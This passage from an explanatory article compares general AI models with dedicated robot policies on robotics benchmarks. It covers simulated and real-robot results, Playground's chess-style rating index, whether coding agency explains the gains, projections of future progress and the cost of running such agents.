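| Model | Type | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | Manipulation | Overall |
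|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Robot policy | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 77.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Robot policy | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 76.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 76.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 76.0 |
| DM0.5 | Robot policy | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 70.8 |

The top overall scores, which also include a robustness test, are nearly equal, but the general models understood the request and the layout of the scene better and handled objects worse. All four scored zero at stacking bowls, mostly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. In separate trials, Astra put a round block into its matching hole but couldn't line up a network cable with its socket.

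Some of the failures came from not working out how to grasp an object. Astra gripped a cooking pot badly when it received only the benchmark's instruction. When the researchers explained how to grasp the pot, the robot took both handles and held it steady, so it was already capable of the necessary movement.

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the harness to see what the model depended on. On ten simple tasks, mostly picking up a specified object, Astra succeeded nine times and averaged 32.5 minutes per task. Without a description of the gripper's shape, it succeeded seven times and took more than twice as long. In four trials of putting a block in a box, removing the record of its earlier actions cut its successes from four to two. In both failures it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed attempts to put it down. These samples are tiny, but the last result matches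 what happens to software agents when a summary leaves out why a fix failed.

### On real machines

Tests on physical robots show the same gap between rough and exact movements. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20.

Newer models have also improved at controlling robots. XDOF, a robot infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks with a real two-armed robot and repeats each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time in November, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and the first to spread out a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier valid attempts.

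A robot can also reach most of the goals in a task without completing it. On LADDER-Lite, a simulated test in which one instruction contains several goals, leading general models reached about 82% of the individual goals but completed only 62.5% to 71.5% of whole tasks. These figures come from 齐 (2026), in *75.7%！清华系具身大脑公司拿下 LADDER-Lite 最高公开成绩*, an article promoting a company with a competing system. That company's agent, which calls on robot skills and checks each result before continuing, reached about 77% of the individual goals but completed 75.7% of the tasks.

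### What Playground's index measures

The company Playground combines results from many robot benchmarks in its Robot Intelligence Index. It also offers to evaluate developers' models, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to progress in the field. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models took first and second place in the index in November, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. Nine of the top ten systems had come out within the previous three months.

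The index works like a chess rating. A lead of 400 points means tenfold odds of getting the higher score when two systems take the same benchmark:

odds = 10^(lead / 400)

GPT-6.2 Astra has a rating of 2,051, which is 801 points higher than that of π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so Astra should outscore π0 on about 100 benchmarks for every one on which it loses. Each additional 120 points or so doubles the odds. The leader's odds against π0 had doubled roughly every five months for two years until September, and since then they have doubled about every five weeks.

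Success rates give a better idea of practical progress than the odds that one system outscores another. A system that completes exactly 12% of tasks in every test would always outscore one that completes exactly 10%, but both would fail too often to be useful in a kitchen. Odds of 100 to 1 therefore do not mean that Astra completes 100 times as many tasks. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months.

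Language models are much further behind on real robots. On the hardest tasks in RoboDojo's real-robot version, the best model fully finishes one in ten attempts. Each attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50 in tokens, so each finished task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115, including the failed attempts.

### Whether agency explains it

Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their results on 13 coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both lists put the models in the same order. One would expect this if robot control were mainly another job for a coding agent, in which the model writes a program, looks at the result and fixes what went wrong.

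The correlation alone doesn't show that, because newer models tend to be better at most things. Zhang and colleagues' tests also give reason to doubt that coding itself is the cause. The models wrote no code and only chose where the grippers should go, yet Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5, so something other than programming must have improved. Williams suggests it was spatial reasoning, since OpenAI had demonstrated Astra building 3D models of a house and a car's transmission. The large benefit of distance estimates in Wang and colleagues' tests fits this explanation, because it shows how much performance depends on knowing where things are.

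The newest leaders don't fit the link with coding either. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, based on models released before October. That gap multiplies its odds of beating any given rival by about nine. Claude Fable 5.2's rating is 190 points higher than predicted. Adding a measure of general intelligence to the prediction barely changes these gaps.

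| Upgrade | Coding percentile | Robot rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 79 to 86 | up 317 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon | 64 to 84 | up 70 points |

Gemini improved far more at coding but far less at controlling robots. Playground believes that laboratories have begun to train their models for robots directly, though it says public results can't establish this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings for professional work, computer use, coding and cybersecurity but none for robotics. The omission is only weak evidence against direct training, since laboratories rarely list everything they train on, and OpenAI's president promoted the model's robotics results after the release.

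Such training is feasible because a simulator can check automatically whether a block is in the box. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) uses this method. Its starting model completed only one of 540 RoboDojo episodes, which suggests that an ordinary reasoning model may have little ability to move a robot arm before it is trained to.

Models trained only on well-known benchmarks should do worse on new ones. Artificial Analysis published its humanoid tasks a week after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the model still led by 13.5 points. The improvement therefore seems broader than training on a few public tests would produce, although training in many other simulators could have produced it.

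Agency most plausibly explains part of how general models caught up with robot policies, though hardly anyone was aiming for that. It lets the models plan, take notes from practice and recover from failed movements. The jump in November probably required something more specific, either training on robots or better perception of space. If agency alone were driving progress in robotics, Gemini 4 Carbon should have improved much more.

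### Three months of data

Playground projects that if the pace since September continues for another year, the best system will go from finishing one in ten of those hardest real-robot tasks to about nine in ten, an 81-fold increase in the odds of success. At the slower pace of the previous two years, it would finish about a quarter, a threefold increase in the odds. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on which period it extrapolates from.

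The recent period is short, and the gains in it were uneven. The leader's odds rose a little more than ninefold in three months, or about 380 points, and 281 of those points came within eight days in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared. Without these two releases, the odds would have doubled only about once over the three months. The earlier trend was also uneven. Doubling every five months means roughly a fivefold rise in a year, but the odds rose only 2.4-fold in the year to August 2026.

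XDOF's results provide a separate check on the steeper projection. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold between two models that OpenAI released eleven weeks apart. An 81-fold rise in a year requires about 2.5-fold every eleven weeks, so progress was fast enough to match the projection. But this is only one comparison between two models, and the tasks differ from those behind the projection. If the November jump came from the first serious training on robots, the next one could be smaller, because a laboratory gets the easiest gains from a new kind of training only once. It could also be larger, if laboratories have barely started to scale up that training.

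Speed and cost would still limit what such agents could do. The projected price of a finished task falls from $115 to $12 only because fewer attempts fail. Each attempt still takes about three minutes, and the tokens cost about $230 per hour of robot time. By comparison, Generalist's GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds. Williams quotes researchers who think one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, and others who object that it is too slow to react and too big to run on the robot if the internet connection drops. At late-2026 prices, it makes more sense to have the agent work out an unfamiliar job once, then use the code it has written or a robot policy to repeat it.
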